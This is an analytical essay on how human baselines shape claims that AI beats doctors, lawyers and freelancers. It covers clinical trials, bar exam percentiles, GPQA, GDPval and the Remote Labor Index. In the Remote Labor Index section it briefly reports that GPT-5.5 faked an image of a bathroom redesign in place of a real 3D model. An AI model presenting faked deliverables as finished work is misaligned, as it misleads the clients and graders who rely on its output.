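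Longer answers could account for some of the 55-point gap. Among the doctors, each additional 100 characters was associated with a score about 0.3 points higher. In an early version of the trial report, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the team warned that doctors with GPT-4 might have done better just because they wrote more. In the final version, adjusting for length cut their advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. If the same rate held for a model, an answer that was 5,000 characters longer, or roughly 800 words, would gain 15 points. Doctors without AI spent an average of eleven and a half minutes on a case, and each extra minute was associated with 0.6 points more, so doubling their time might have added only about seven points.

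These are extrapolations from correlations, and they could be well off for a model that writes far more than any doctor in the trial. But there is other evidence that length doesn't fully explain the scores. GPT-4, working alone with no time limit, had a median of only 42% on the same rubric. Li's statement that a focused doctor "cannot reach as many rubric items" is right as a tendency, but a participant could come close to full marks. One example answer published with the trial, from a case about an irregular heartbeat, scored 21 points out of 23.

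The effect of changing graders is harder to assess because nobody has measured it. Brodeur and colleagues put the model's lead over doctors without AI at 48.4 points, with an interval from 38.3 to 58.5. That interval reflects variation between cases and between answers, but not the possibility that the second pair of graders was more generous than the first panel, since no answer went to both. An inexpensive check would be to mix some of the doctors' old answers with the model's and have the new graders mark them all blind. If the doctors' scores stayed near 34%, this objection would no longer apply.

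o1-preview probably covered substantially more of the experts' list than the doctors did, though the size of its lead is uncertain. Because the rubric had no deductions, we cannot tell from the scores whether the model's plans would have been better for patients.

### Does the advantage follow the scoring method?

Li also argues that the model's lead is largest in experiments where graders reward long lists, and small or absent where they measure focused judgement. If so, the scoring method would explain much of the paper's main result.

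Some of the details do not fit his account. He counts cannot-miss diagnoses as a test of focused judgement, but the measure is the share of dangerous conditions that appear on a list. That should favour anyone who lists more, yet the model had no significant advantage. He treats the six unpublished cases as showing a small or absent lead, but the estimated lead was 20 points, though with a wide interval. He also notes that on the 101 puzzles doctors had also attempted, the model's accuracy rose from 66.3% for its first diagnosis to 81.2% for its first ten, and he attributes the difference to listing more diagnoses. But the model also beat the doctors on the first diagnosis alone, where a long list does not help.

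He also makes a plain error in his summary when he says that the doctors in five of the experiments worked on different cases from the model. In the management comparison, the cases were identical. His broader complaint about historical baselines still holds, because the graders, time limits and dates differed.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment had a concurrent baseline. According to the preprint, the team randomly selected patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were then admitted to hospital. It extracted the text of each patient's record at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care.

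Two senior doctors of internal medicine and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Two other doctors, who co-wrote the study, had reviewed the complete records, including later visits, to determine each patient's final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. To hide differences in style, the team used software to turn every answer into a plain ranked list with the abbreviations spelled out. Asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%.

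The table shows the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it, with the equivalent number of patients out of 76 in brackets.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

These differences are much smaller than the gap between 89% and 34%, but they are much easier to interpret because the cases, the information, the limit of five diagnoses and the graders were the same for everyone. At triage, o1 found the diagnosis in 9 more patients than one doctor and 13 more than the other. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

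Li, who considers this the paper's strongest experiment, describes the model and the doctors as equivalent at admission, but the data do not establish that. The model was correct on 62 of 76 cases and the first doctor on 60. A simple calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives an interval for the difference from about 10 percentage points in the doctor's favour to 15 in the model's. Li also says the percentages show how often the correct diagnosis was at the top of the list, but it could have been anywhere among the five.

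He sees the shrinking lead as a sign that the model's advantage depends on scarce information. That may be true, although the lead over the second doctor grew slightly between triage and the emergency assessment, from 13 patients to 15. The lead could also have shrunk at admission because the text at that stage included the admitting team's assessment and plan. The model and the doctors could all see what the team thought was wrong with the patient, and readers who see the same opinion tend to give the same answer.

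The concurrent comparison in this experiment included only two doctors, who differed from each other by 4 patients at triage and 7 at admission. Two other doctors might have closed the gap with o1 or widened it. The abstract of the *Science* paper refers to a baseline of hundreds of physicians, which is correct for the study as a whole, but nearly all of them took part in the earlier studies.

They were also internists, not emergency doctors. Internists rarely work from a triage note, but they do assess patients at admission, where the model's lead was smallest. Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objected to the comparison in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* after headlines announced that AI had beaten emergency physicians at their job. The broadcaster NPR later corrected its headline. Panthagani also objected to the task. An emergency doctor who sees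 a patient with chest pain first wants to exclude whatever could kill them, so a good list of five diagnoses may be full of unlikely but dangerous conditions. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, that list scores badly even though the doctor did the right thing. Counting missed emergencies would be a better test of triage.

The way patients were selected limits the result similarly. Everyone in the sample was ill enough to be admitted, so the experiment gives no information about the many people emergency departments examine and send home. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, added in the Science Media Centre collection that the paper does not analyse where the model fails. Its errors could be concentrated among older patients or those who speak little English, and the average score would not show this.

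### What the authors and outside experts made of it

Several specialists praised the study. Aldo Faisal, a professor at Imperial College London, called the evaluation "exemplary" and cited its many physician baselines, blinded comparison on real emergency cases and validated rubrics. Carneiro thought the paper was excellent. Both were comparing it with a field in which most studies of language models had no physician baseline, as Brodeur and colleagues point out, and by that standard their praise is fair.

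However, it fits the emergency experiment better than the rest. Goh and colleagues reported that no one had gathered evidence of the management rubric's validity outside their own trial. Faisal, who leads a project to build a rival medical model, said that good results on cases from Boston reveal little about an elderly patient in London. Carneiro objected to the press release, which described the model as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model gave a second opinion on paper and made no decisions.

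Brodeur and colleagues list many of the same limits. Their tests used only text, while a doctor also sees the patient, hears how they speak and looks at their scans. The cases covered internal and emergency medicine but not, for instance, surgery. Clinicians had tidied up many of the written cases for teaching, which may have made them easier for a model than real records. The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because the urgent decisions in an emergency department are about which patients to treat first and where to send them. They ask for prospective trials.

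Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told NPR in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that his main conclusion was that the model works with messy data from a real emergency department. He doubted that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. In a later interview with Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he said the study showed that the models' diagnostic performance is not an artefact of written cases. The emergency results support him, though the model's lead at triage was 12 to 17 points. The 55-point gap in management scores adds little to the argument.

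### One bar exam score, four percentiles

A historical baseline can mislead even when it comes from many highly motivated people tested under standard conditions. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Examination, which aspiring lawyers take in many US states. Its score was 298 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so the 90th percentile claim depended on which test-takers GPT-4 was compared with.

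Eric Martínez examined that choice in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). GPT-4's reported 90th percentile appeared to come from figures for people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most candidates take it in July, after law school. Many of those who take it in February have already failed once, and the February group scores considerably lower. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups, both for its total score of 298 and for the essay part alone.

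| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | Not given |
| July candidates | Below the 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row. Changing only the people it was compared with moved it from the top tenth to just below the middle. The last two rows are estimates that rely on statistical assumptions, because the examiners do not publish full score distributions for those groups, but GPT-4's rank clearly falls.

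The right row to use depends on the claim. First-time candidates are the natural comparison for a claim that GPT-4 could do as well as a new law graduate. The people who passed are closer to the "lawyers" that most readers of the original announcement probably had in mind. They still differ from practising lawyers, many of whom would do worse on the exam today than when they had just revised for it. Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice part but questioned the essay marks, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. The essay percentiles could be too high or too low for that reason as well.

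### The expert score on GPQA

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from late 2023, and developers have often used it to claim expert-level performance in science. The experts who answered the questions had a PhD in the relevant subject or were studying for one. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), they scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised themselves, while the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7% in December 2024.

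o3's 87.7% and the experts' 65% come from different sets of questions. o3's score is for a subset of GPQA called Diamond, while the experts' score is for a broader set. The Diamond questions were selected largely because GPQA's expert checkers had answered them correctly, so those experts' original score on Diamond would be inflated. In September 2024, OpenAI avoided this problem by recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored about 70%, and o1 scored higher. For GPQA, using 65%, 70% or 74% as the expert score changes the date on which models overtook the experts by a few months at most.

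## Doctors and AI given the same cases

With a concurrent baseline, like the one in the emergency experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a gap between doctors and AI can't be due to different cases or graders. But the baseline doesn't show whether the doctors worked under conditions in which they are normally competent. Suppose the four radiologists in the pneumonia example had to read the 80 films as small, low-resolution pictures because the program takes images in that format. Both sides would have the same cases, information and graders. But the radiologists might find 70% of the pneumonias instead of 84%, and the program, still finding 85%, would lead by 15 points even though the radiologists normally do about as well. Several prominent comparisons published since 2025 restricted doctors in similar ways.

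### Working without references or colleagues

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO on 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI then asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions and provides test results, inventing plausible ones for tests the published case doesn't include. Another model grades the diagnosis against the published one. In MAI-DxO, a single language model simulates a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and another who vetoes tests that are poor value.

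The 21 doctors came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience; 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best of them scored 41%. MAI-DxO scored 79.9% in an economical configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one, which combines the work of several panels. OpenAI's o3, the model it runs on, scored 78.6% without the panel, so most of the lead over the doctors came from the model.

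The AI's figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' cover only the latest 56. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so this difference does not inflate the gap between AI and doctors. Most of the 56 cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the result is unlikely to be due to the models having seen the cases in training.

The team told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other outside resource. The original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also now show AI-written summaries, so the study might have ended up measuring another AI. The team set no limit on time or tests but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as they could. Each doctor completed 36 cases on average, at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours in total.

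Nori and colleagues call their human result a "first-order approximation". They acknowledge that generalists would refer many such patients to specialists, and that working doctors can consult colleagues, textbooks and search engines. Their cases included no healthy patients, so they could not measure false alarms.

The study therefore compared a simulated panel with a doctor working alone. The researchers ask whether AI should instead be compared with a hospital team, but do not answer. Part of the answer is known for these cases, because doctors with specialists, laboratories and as much time as they needed reached a diagnosis in every one, and those diagnoses were used for grading. The 19.9% is the score of a generalist working from memory on cases that the journal chose for their difficulty. Doubling it would still leave the doctors at half of MAI-DxO's accuracy, so the system is clearly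 good at these puzzles, but the abstract's "four times higher" is much less informative about how well doctors diagnose at work.

### Consultations by text chat

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE, Google's language-model system for medical conversations, with 20 primary care doctors from Canada and India on 159 scenarios. For each scenario, a trained actor playing the patient had two typed consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three specialists then rated the diagnoses, plans and conversations, also without knowing their source.

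AMIE's diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis on each list or the first ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including politeness, listening and putting the patient at ease.

Doctors rarely see patients by live text chat. Tu and colleagues state that the format was unfamiliar to the participants, that the study does not represent usual practice, and that the lack of voice and visual cues may have been an unfair disadvantage. The doctors had two pilot sessions to prepare, while AMIE's developers generated 11,686 simulated chat consultations for each round of its training. Nearly all the scenarios also involved a disease, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out.

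The chat window probably affected the doctors' diagnoses less than their ratings for manner. When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' consultations, it diagnosed about as accurately as it had from its own conversations. The doctors had evidently asked the right questions but drawn weaker conclusions from the answers. An unfamiliar interface doesn't explain that well, although typing against the clock may have made it somewhat harder for them to concentrate.

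*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) provides newer evidence on bedside manner. Doctors saw the actors by video, while AMIE had a video version and a text version. The actors gave ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Doctors by video | AMIE by video | AMIE by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being polite | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Putting the patient at ease | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
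| Listening | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Assessing the condition | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In the video study, AMIE and the doctors did not differ significantly on the first three ratings, though AMIE had scored higher on all three in the text-only study. The doctors' return to a familiar medium probably explains much of this shift, but it may not explain all of it, because the system had also changed between the two studies. The doctors still scored significantly lower on assessing the condition, which fits the result from the transcripts.

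*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version of AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios of three visits each, again by text chat. This time both could use a library of British clinical guidelines, which the doctors could read for as long as they liked after each consultation. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases after the first visit and the doctors' in 72%. After the third visit the figures were 98% and 81%.

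After the first visit, AMIE's recommended treatments were precise enough 96% of the time and the doctors' 62%, one of the largest gaps. The interface may again have played a part, because the doctors typed their orders as free text, without the hospital software that often fills in standard doses or the pharmacists who check prescriptions. A doctor who typed "start an antibiotic" would lose the mark for precision, but at work the software or a pharmacist would prompt them to specify which one. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, made a similar point in The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, attributing many of the reported advantages to "precision and completeness of plans" more than to clinical correctness. Still, the specialists also found AMIE's plans free of significant errors more often after the third visit (98% to 89%), and missing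 doses alone may not account for that.

Liévin and colleagues list further limits. The doctors practised in Canada and India, so they may have been unfamiliar with the British guidelines. The cases were constructed to have definite answers. The visits were a day or two apart instead of weeks or months, which probably helped the doctors by giving them less time to forget the patient. The team does not consider AMIE ready for clinical care.

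### A hospital made of software

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. Its cases come from past emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A second AI plays each patient and answers from the history in the record. MIRA questions the patient, requests an examination, orders tests and scans, prescribes drugs and admits the patient with a diagnosis.

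Four board-certified doctors from a German university hospital, with 7 to 11 years of practice, split 311 of the cases. They diagnosed 78.1% correctly and MIRA 87.8%, a difference of about 30 patients. A second group of six doctors, four of them trainees, scored 71.1% on the same cases. MIRA's lead over the board-certified group was widest for pancreatitis (95.2% to 78.6%), and it had no lead for pancreatic cancer. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* said that none of the patients in the AMIE and MIRA studies were real. This is true of AMIE, whose patients were actors, but only partly true of MIRA, whose cases used real people's test results and diagnoses.

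The doctors had the same information and range of actions as MIRA. They had no limit on the length of the conversation, while MIRA had to finish within about 20 turns. The doctors worked through a chat box and a screen of checkboxes. One referee described the task as "optimized for an AI agent not a human" in the comments Nature published as *Peer Review File* (2026).

Some details of the design support that criticism. The software listed 246 laboratory tests individually. It left out panels, which let doctors order a standard group of tests, such as a blood count, all at once, because the team wanted to make the task harder for the AI. But this made ordering more laborious for the doctors, who had to tick 40 boxes to order 40 tests, than for a model that could simply output a list. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, and the board-certified doctors requested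 28.3%.

The doctors also requested a physical examination in only 87.8% of cases, compared with MIRA's 97.1%. Experienced doctors are unlikely to leave one emergency patient in eight unexamined. In person, they examine patients without having to order it, so on a screen they may have forgotten to click. The doctors requested no examination in roughly 38 cases, more than MIRA's 30-case lead in correct diagnoses, but this can explain the lead only if the doctors' wrong diagnoses were concentrated in those cases.

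An early draft of the paper contained a clearer case of graders marking a working habit as an error. On recording the medicines a patient already took, the AI scored 94.6% and the mixed group of six doctors scored 5.1%. The instructions were to prescribe each drug, but some of the doctors wrote "continue home meds", a common shorthand in emergency departments, and got no credit for it. After a referee objected, the team counted the phrase as a full match. A referee then noted that the board-certified doctors still departed from the record in 11.5% of decisions, a far smaller shortfall than the original score implied.

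The same referee had asked the team to survey the doctors about how realistic the simulation was. The researchers replied that it was too late for the doctors to remember reliably, and that their successful completion of the tasks was "a strong implicit validation". Completing the tasks is weak evidence of realism, since people can finish a task that is little like their job.

Contamination may also have given MIRA an advantage over the doctors, because its main model, GPT-4o, may have memorised the Boston records during training. The records belong to MIMIC-IV, a database open to any researcher who registers, and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether GPT-4o was trained on it. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely because of the registration requirement, but they acknowledge that their results may be an upper bound. The patients were treated between 2008 and 2019, so, unlike the MAI-DxO study,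 this one had no cases from after the model's training for comparison.

The doctors also came from a different health system. Germany has no separate specialty of emergency medicine, and junior doctors run most emergency departments with specialists on call. Four board-certified doctors are a demanding comparison group by German standards, but they are not a substitute for American emergency physicians, who see such patients every day. The difference probably matters more for tests and procedures, which the study scored by agreement with what the Boston hospital had done, than for diagnosis, since appendicitis is the same disease in both countries.

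A referee asked the MIRA team to write that the AI had outperformed six physicians in a simulated record system. The final abstract mentions the simulation but still reports that MIRA "outperformed physicians". TU Dresden's announcement, *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), is worded more carefully and refers to "the physician comparison groups".

### Are equal restrictions fair?

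Restricting the doctors makes sense. A study no longer measures diagnosis if one side can look up the answer, and if the two sides see different information, nobody can tell whether the winner reasoned better or just knew more. The AI systems were restricted too, since none could examine a patient or phone a specialist. When doctors lose under those conditions, the AI has done something better than they did.

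However, the same rule can put one side at a greater disadvantage. A ban on books takes little away from a language model, which has absorbed a great deal of medical literature in training, but part of a doctor's skill is knowing what to look up and whom to ask. A headline that "AI beats doctors" then describes a comparison between an AI working much as usual and doctors working without some of their usual resources.

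Liévin and colleagues measured how much references help, but only on questions about medicines. They gave AMIE and primary care doctors 600 multiple-choice questions drawn from American and British drug references. In one condition, both answered without references. In the other, the doctors received the relevant drug labels and AMIE could search for them.

| Questions | Doctors without references | AMIE without references | Doctors with references | AMIE with references |
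|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 46.6% | 52.8% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Harder (318) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 47.8% | 57.9% |

References helped both sides by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed. On this evidence, a closed-book test can rank AI and doctors correctly even though it understates what both can do. But comparing one side's open-book score with the other's closed-book score would be seriously misleading. On the easier questions, AMIE with references leads doctors without them by 27 points, while doctors with references lead AMIE without them by 15. The size of these effects may not carry over to other tasks, because the team selected questions that Google's Gemini model could answer only when given the label, which probably exaggerates the value of references.

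Whether a restriction is acceptable depends on the question a reader wants to answer.

| Question | Human side it requires | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws better conclusions from the same facts, unaided? | Doctors without references | Nori and colleagues; the transcript check by Tu and colleagues |
| Who would do better in a text-chat service? | Doctors with practice in text chat | Tu and colleagues and Liévin and colleagues, with doctors new to it |
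| Who handles an emergency case better through this record software? | Doctors who use the software daily | Ferber and colleagues, with doctors new to it |
| Would patients get a better diagnosis from the AI than from ordinary care? | Doctors with their usual tools, colleagues and patients | None of these studies |

Most headlines appear to answer the last question. Researchers could get closer to answering it while still running a controlled experiment. Microsoft's team had to keep doctors off the internet because its cases were published there, but it could have let them use printed textbooks and ask colleagues. With unpublished cases, a team could test two groups of doctors, one restricted and one with its normal resources, to measure how much the restrictions lowered the doctors' scores.

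### What to report about the human side

The same problem arises whenever experts take a test designed around an AI. In a hypothetical example, a company reports that its system finds 75% of the risky clauses in a set of contracts and that lawyers find 60%. The lawyers worked in a web form, with 20 minutes per contract and no access to their firm's checklists or a legal database. Under their normal working conditions, the same lawyers would have found 80%. The company measured the 60% accurately, but it would be wrong to conclude that the system outperforms lawyers in their normal work.

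A report on any such comparison should therefore state which tools the experts could use and which of their usual ones they lacked. It should state how much time they had and how much they used, because a generous limit means little if the instructions reward speed. It should also state how much they were paid and what the pay depended on, since a flat fee per case encourages them to hurry. Finally, it should state how much they had practiced with the test and whether they normally do this work in this form. The doctors in the AMIE studies were experienced at consultations but new to holding them by live chat, which the description "board-certified physicians" doesn't convey.

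The best way to find out what experts would score in their normal work is to test some of them under their usual conditions, even if the group is small. Without such a test, it is risky to assume that they would score higher than the study reports. Restrictions usually lower the reported score, but a quiet room, full attention and a short gap between visits can raise it. A claim can avoid this problem by including the restriction. For example, Nori and colleagues' data support the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses difficult published cases far more accurately than generalists working alone without references.

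## Professionals and AI given the same paid work

The doctors in those studies did an unfamiliar version of their job. Outside medicine, some researchers instead collect work that professionals produced with their usual tools, give an AI the same instructions and files, and ask graders to compare the results. Two large tests of this kind came out in autumn 2025. The best AI equalled or beat the professional in nearly half of the comparisons in one test and on 2.5% of projects in the other.

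### Office tasks from 44 occupations

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tried to sample the digital part of the American economy. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product, and from each they chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and estate agents.

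Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The same person supplied both, so the human baseline for each task is the work of the person who set it. Other experts reviewed each task about five times and checked, among other things, that a colleague in the same occupation could complete it from the information given. OpenAI says the average task takes an expert seven hours. For the 220 tasks it has made public, the median is five hours, and the paper gives two different averages, 6.7 and 9.5 hours. All of these times are based on the professionals' own estimates.

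OpenAI scored the public tasks by blind pairwise grading, in which an expert from the same occupation sees the request and ranks the unlabelled deliverables. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which made nearly 2,000 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour. The professionals and the AI therefore had the same tasks and graders, and the professionals did not have to work through a chat window or a screen of checkboxes.

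The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised an AI's work could have scored it higher or lower as a result, and no one has measured which happened more.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, equalling or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 39.0%, about three times the 12.5% of GPT-4o, a model from the year before. Margondai and colleagues discount the result because OpenAI was grading its own products. That is a fair general worry, but OpenAI would probably not have ranked a competitor's model first if it had been favouring its own.

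### What the win rate counts

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work, but the 47.6% also includes ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that the public leaderboard gives the rate both with and without ties. The two can differ a lot. For example, graders might prefer the AI's work in 30% of comparisons and the professional's in 52%, and call the other 18% ties. The AI would then score 30% on wins alone, 39% if a tie counts as half a win, and 48% if it counts as a full win.

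Counting ties as wins also raises the score at which the two sides are equal above 50%. With 18% ties, two equally good professionals would each win 41% of comparisons and "win or tie" 59%. A model that wins or ties 50% is therefore still somewhat behind.

Graders often disagreed. OpenAI scored each pair of graders 1 for the same verdict, 0 for opposite verdicts and 0.5 when only one of them declared a tie, and the average was 0.71. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would average 0.5. Random grading errors move a win rate towards 50%, which makes the worse side look better than it is. If an AI's work is truly better on 20% of tasks and graders pick the wrong winner 15% of the time, its measured win rate will be 29%. If its work is truly better on 80%, the measured rate will be 71%. Such errors would have overstated the models' performance in 2025 and would overstate the professionals'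 performance now.

Models have since moved ahead of professionals on this test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. How ties are counted hardly matters for GPT-5.5, because graders preferred the professional in only 15.1% of comparisons. The two could be level only if about 70% of comparisons were ties.

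More recent rankings on these tasks mostly leave people out. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs models on the 220 public tasks and rates the models against each other. In its *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), a lead of nearly 150 points corresponds to winning about 70% of direct comparisons. Such ratings show which model is better, but not how any model compares with a professional. The requests and reference files have also been public since 2025, which raises the risk that models have been trained on them.

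### What a single round leaves out

Graders judged 89% of GDPval's tasks to be well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would be at work. But much of professional work is finding out what the client wants. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or talking to other people. The clinical studies left out many of the same parts of a doctor's work.

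OpenAI tested one part of this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length. The short versions left out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. But the professionals had produced their deliverables with full knowledge of the task, and no one gave the short versions to other professionals, who might also have done worse.

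A finished deliverable also needs checking. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average, but an expert then needed 109 minutes to review a deliverable. If the expert lets GPT-5 try once and redoes the whole task whenever its work is worse, the expected time is 360 minutes, made up of 4.5 for the model, 109 for the review and 61% of 404 for redoing the task. That is only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. This estimate understates the saving, because some work that loses a comparison is still usable, but it leaves out the harm from any serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

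### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses past work that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, plus some projects from elsewhere. The test has 240 projects, including product animations, architectural plans, browser games, logos and data dashboards. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9 hours. The median cost was $200 and the average was $633.

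An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three graders then compare its work with the freelancer's, knowing which is which, and vote on whether it passes. The work passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Manus, the best agent at launch, passed six projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed four. Most failures fell far short. Of all deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. One video, for example, ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

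High agreement between graders is easy to reach when nearly every project fails, so the 94.4% that Mazeika and colleagues report doesn't show that their grading was more reliable than GDPval's, where agreement was 71%. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team's other checks are more informative. It re-examined every pass, and it also regraded 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no work that graders had wrongly failed. With no such errors in a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, so the true automation rate could have been about 8%.

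The choice of projects also lowered the score. The team excluded content writing because AI could already do many such projects, and it also excluded business writing, advertising copy, and work that needs teamwork or contact with the client. Dropping solved tasks makes sense in a test designed to track progress, but it means 2.5% is not an estimate for remote work in general. The paper overreaches when it concludes that most economically valuable remote work "currently remains far beyond" AI's capabilities.

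Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or 99 of 240 projects. Sampling error from the selection of projects alone gives that score an interval of about 35% to 48%.

Better models explain only part of the rise. At launch, some agents had a default limit of one hour per session, and a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. By July the agents had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 or $150 per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. Nobody has measured how much of the rise to 15.8% came from these changes. The latest jump probably came more from the model, since Fable 5.1 scores 17.9% in Anthropic's table.

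The results also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its pass rate on older models matched the human graders'. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human graders, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge that can't reliably operate the 3D software will miss this. Scale AI's staff run the index's official human evaluations, while Anthropic's product page lists the 41.3% without naming the graders.

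### Why the two scores were so far apart

In autumn 2025, the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Those scores came from different models, but the gap is also large when one model is tested on both. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, and in 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 6.3%. The gap therefore comes from the tests or from the software around the model.

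| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, design, audio, games |
| Writing | Included | Main categories excluded |
| Median expert time | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Instructions | Complete, one round | Complete, one round |
| Graders know which work is human | No | Yes |
| Average time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
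| AI succeeds if | Graders prefer its work or call a tie | Its work is as good and a client would accept it |

A stricter pass criterion does not seem to explain why GPT-5 scored only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, far below its GDPval result. The Remote Labor Index requires the AI's work to be as good as the freelancer's, which is close to GDPval's standard of a win or a tie, and GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its GDPval comparisons. OpenAI asked more experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. Their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases they thought the model's work was better than the human's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, which means that roughly 18% or fewer of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. If GDPval had required only acceptable work, GPT-5 would therefore have scored about 80%.

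The effect of blinding is unknown, because nobody has graded the freelance projects blind or GDPval's tasks with the AI's work labelled. Graders who know that a machine made something may look harder for faults. But that can explain only part of the gap, because a corrupted file fails whether or not the grading is blind.

Project length doesn't explain much of the difference either. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, but the Center for AI Safety found in July 2026 that success on the Remote Labor Index was flat or rose slightly with the time a freelancer had needed. A model may need only minutes to compose a sound effect that takes a person hours, but models still can't transcribe a short piece of music, which a musician can do quickly.

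The two tests differ less than one might expect in how fully they specify the work. Both teams made sure the instructions were complete, and the freelance agents were told not to ask questions. OpenAI's experiment with shortened requests suggests that detail matters, but no one has compared how detailed the two tests' instructions are.

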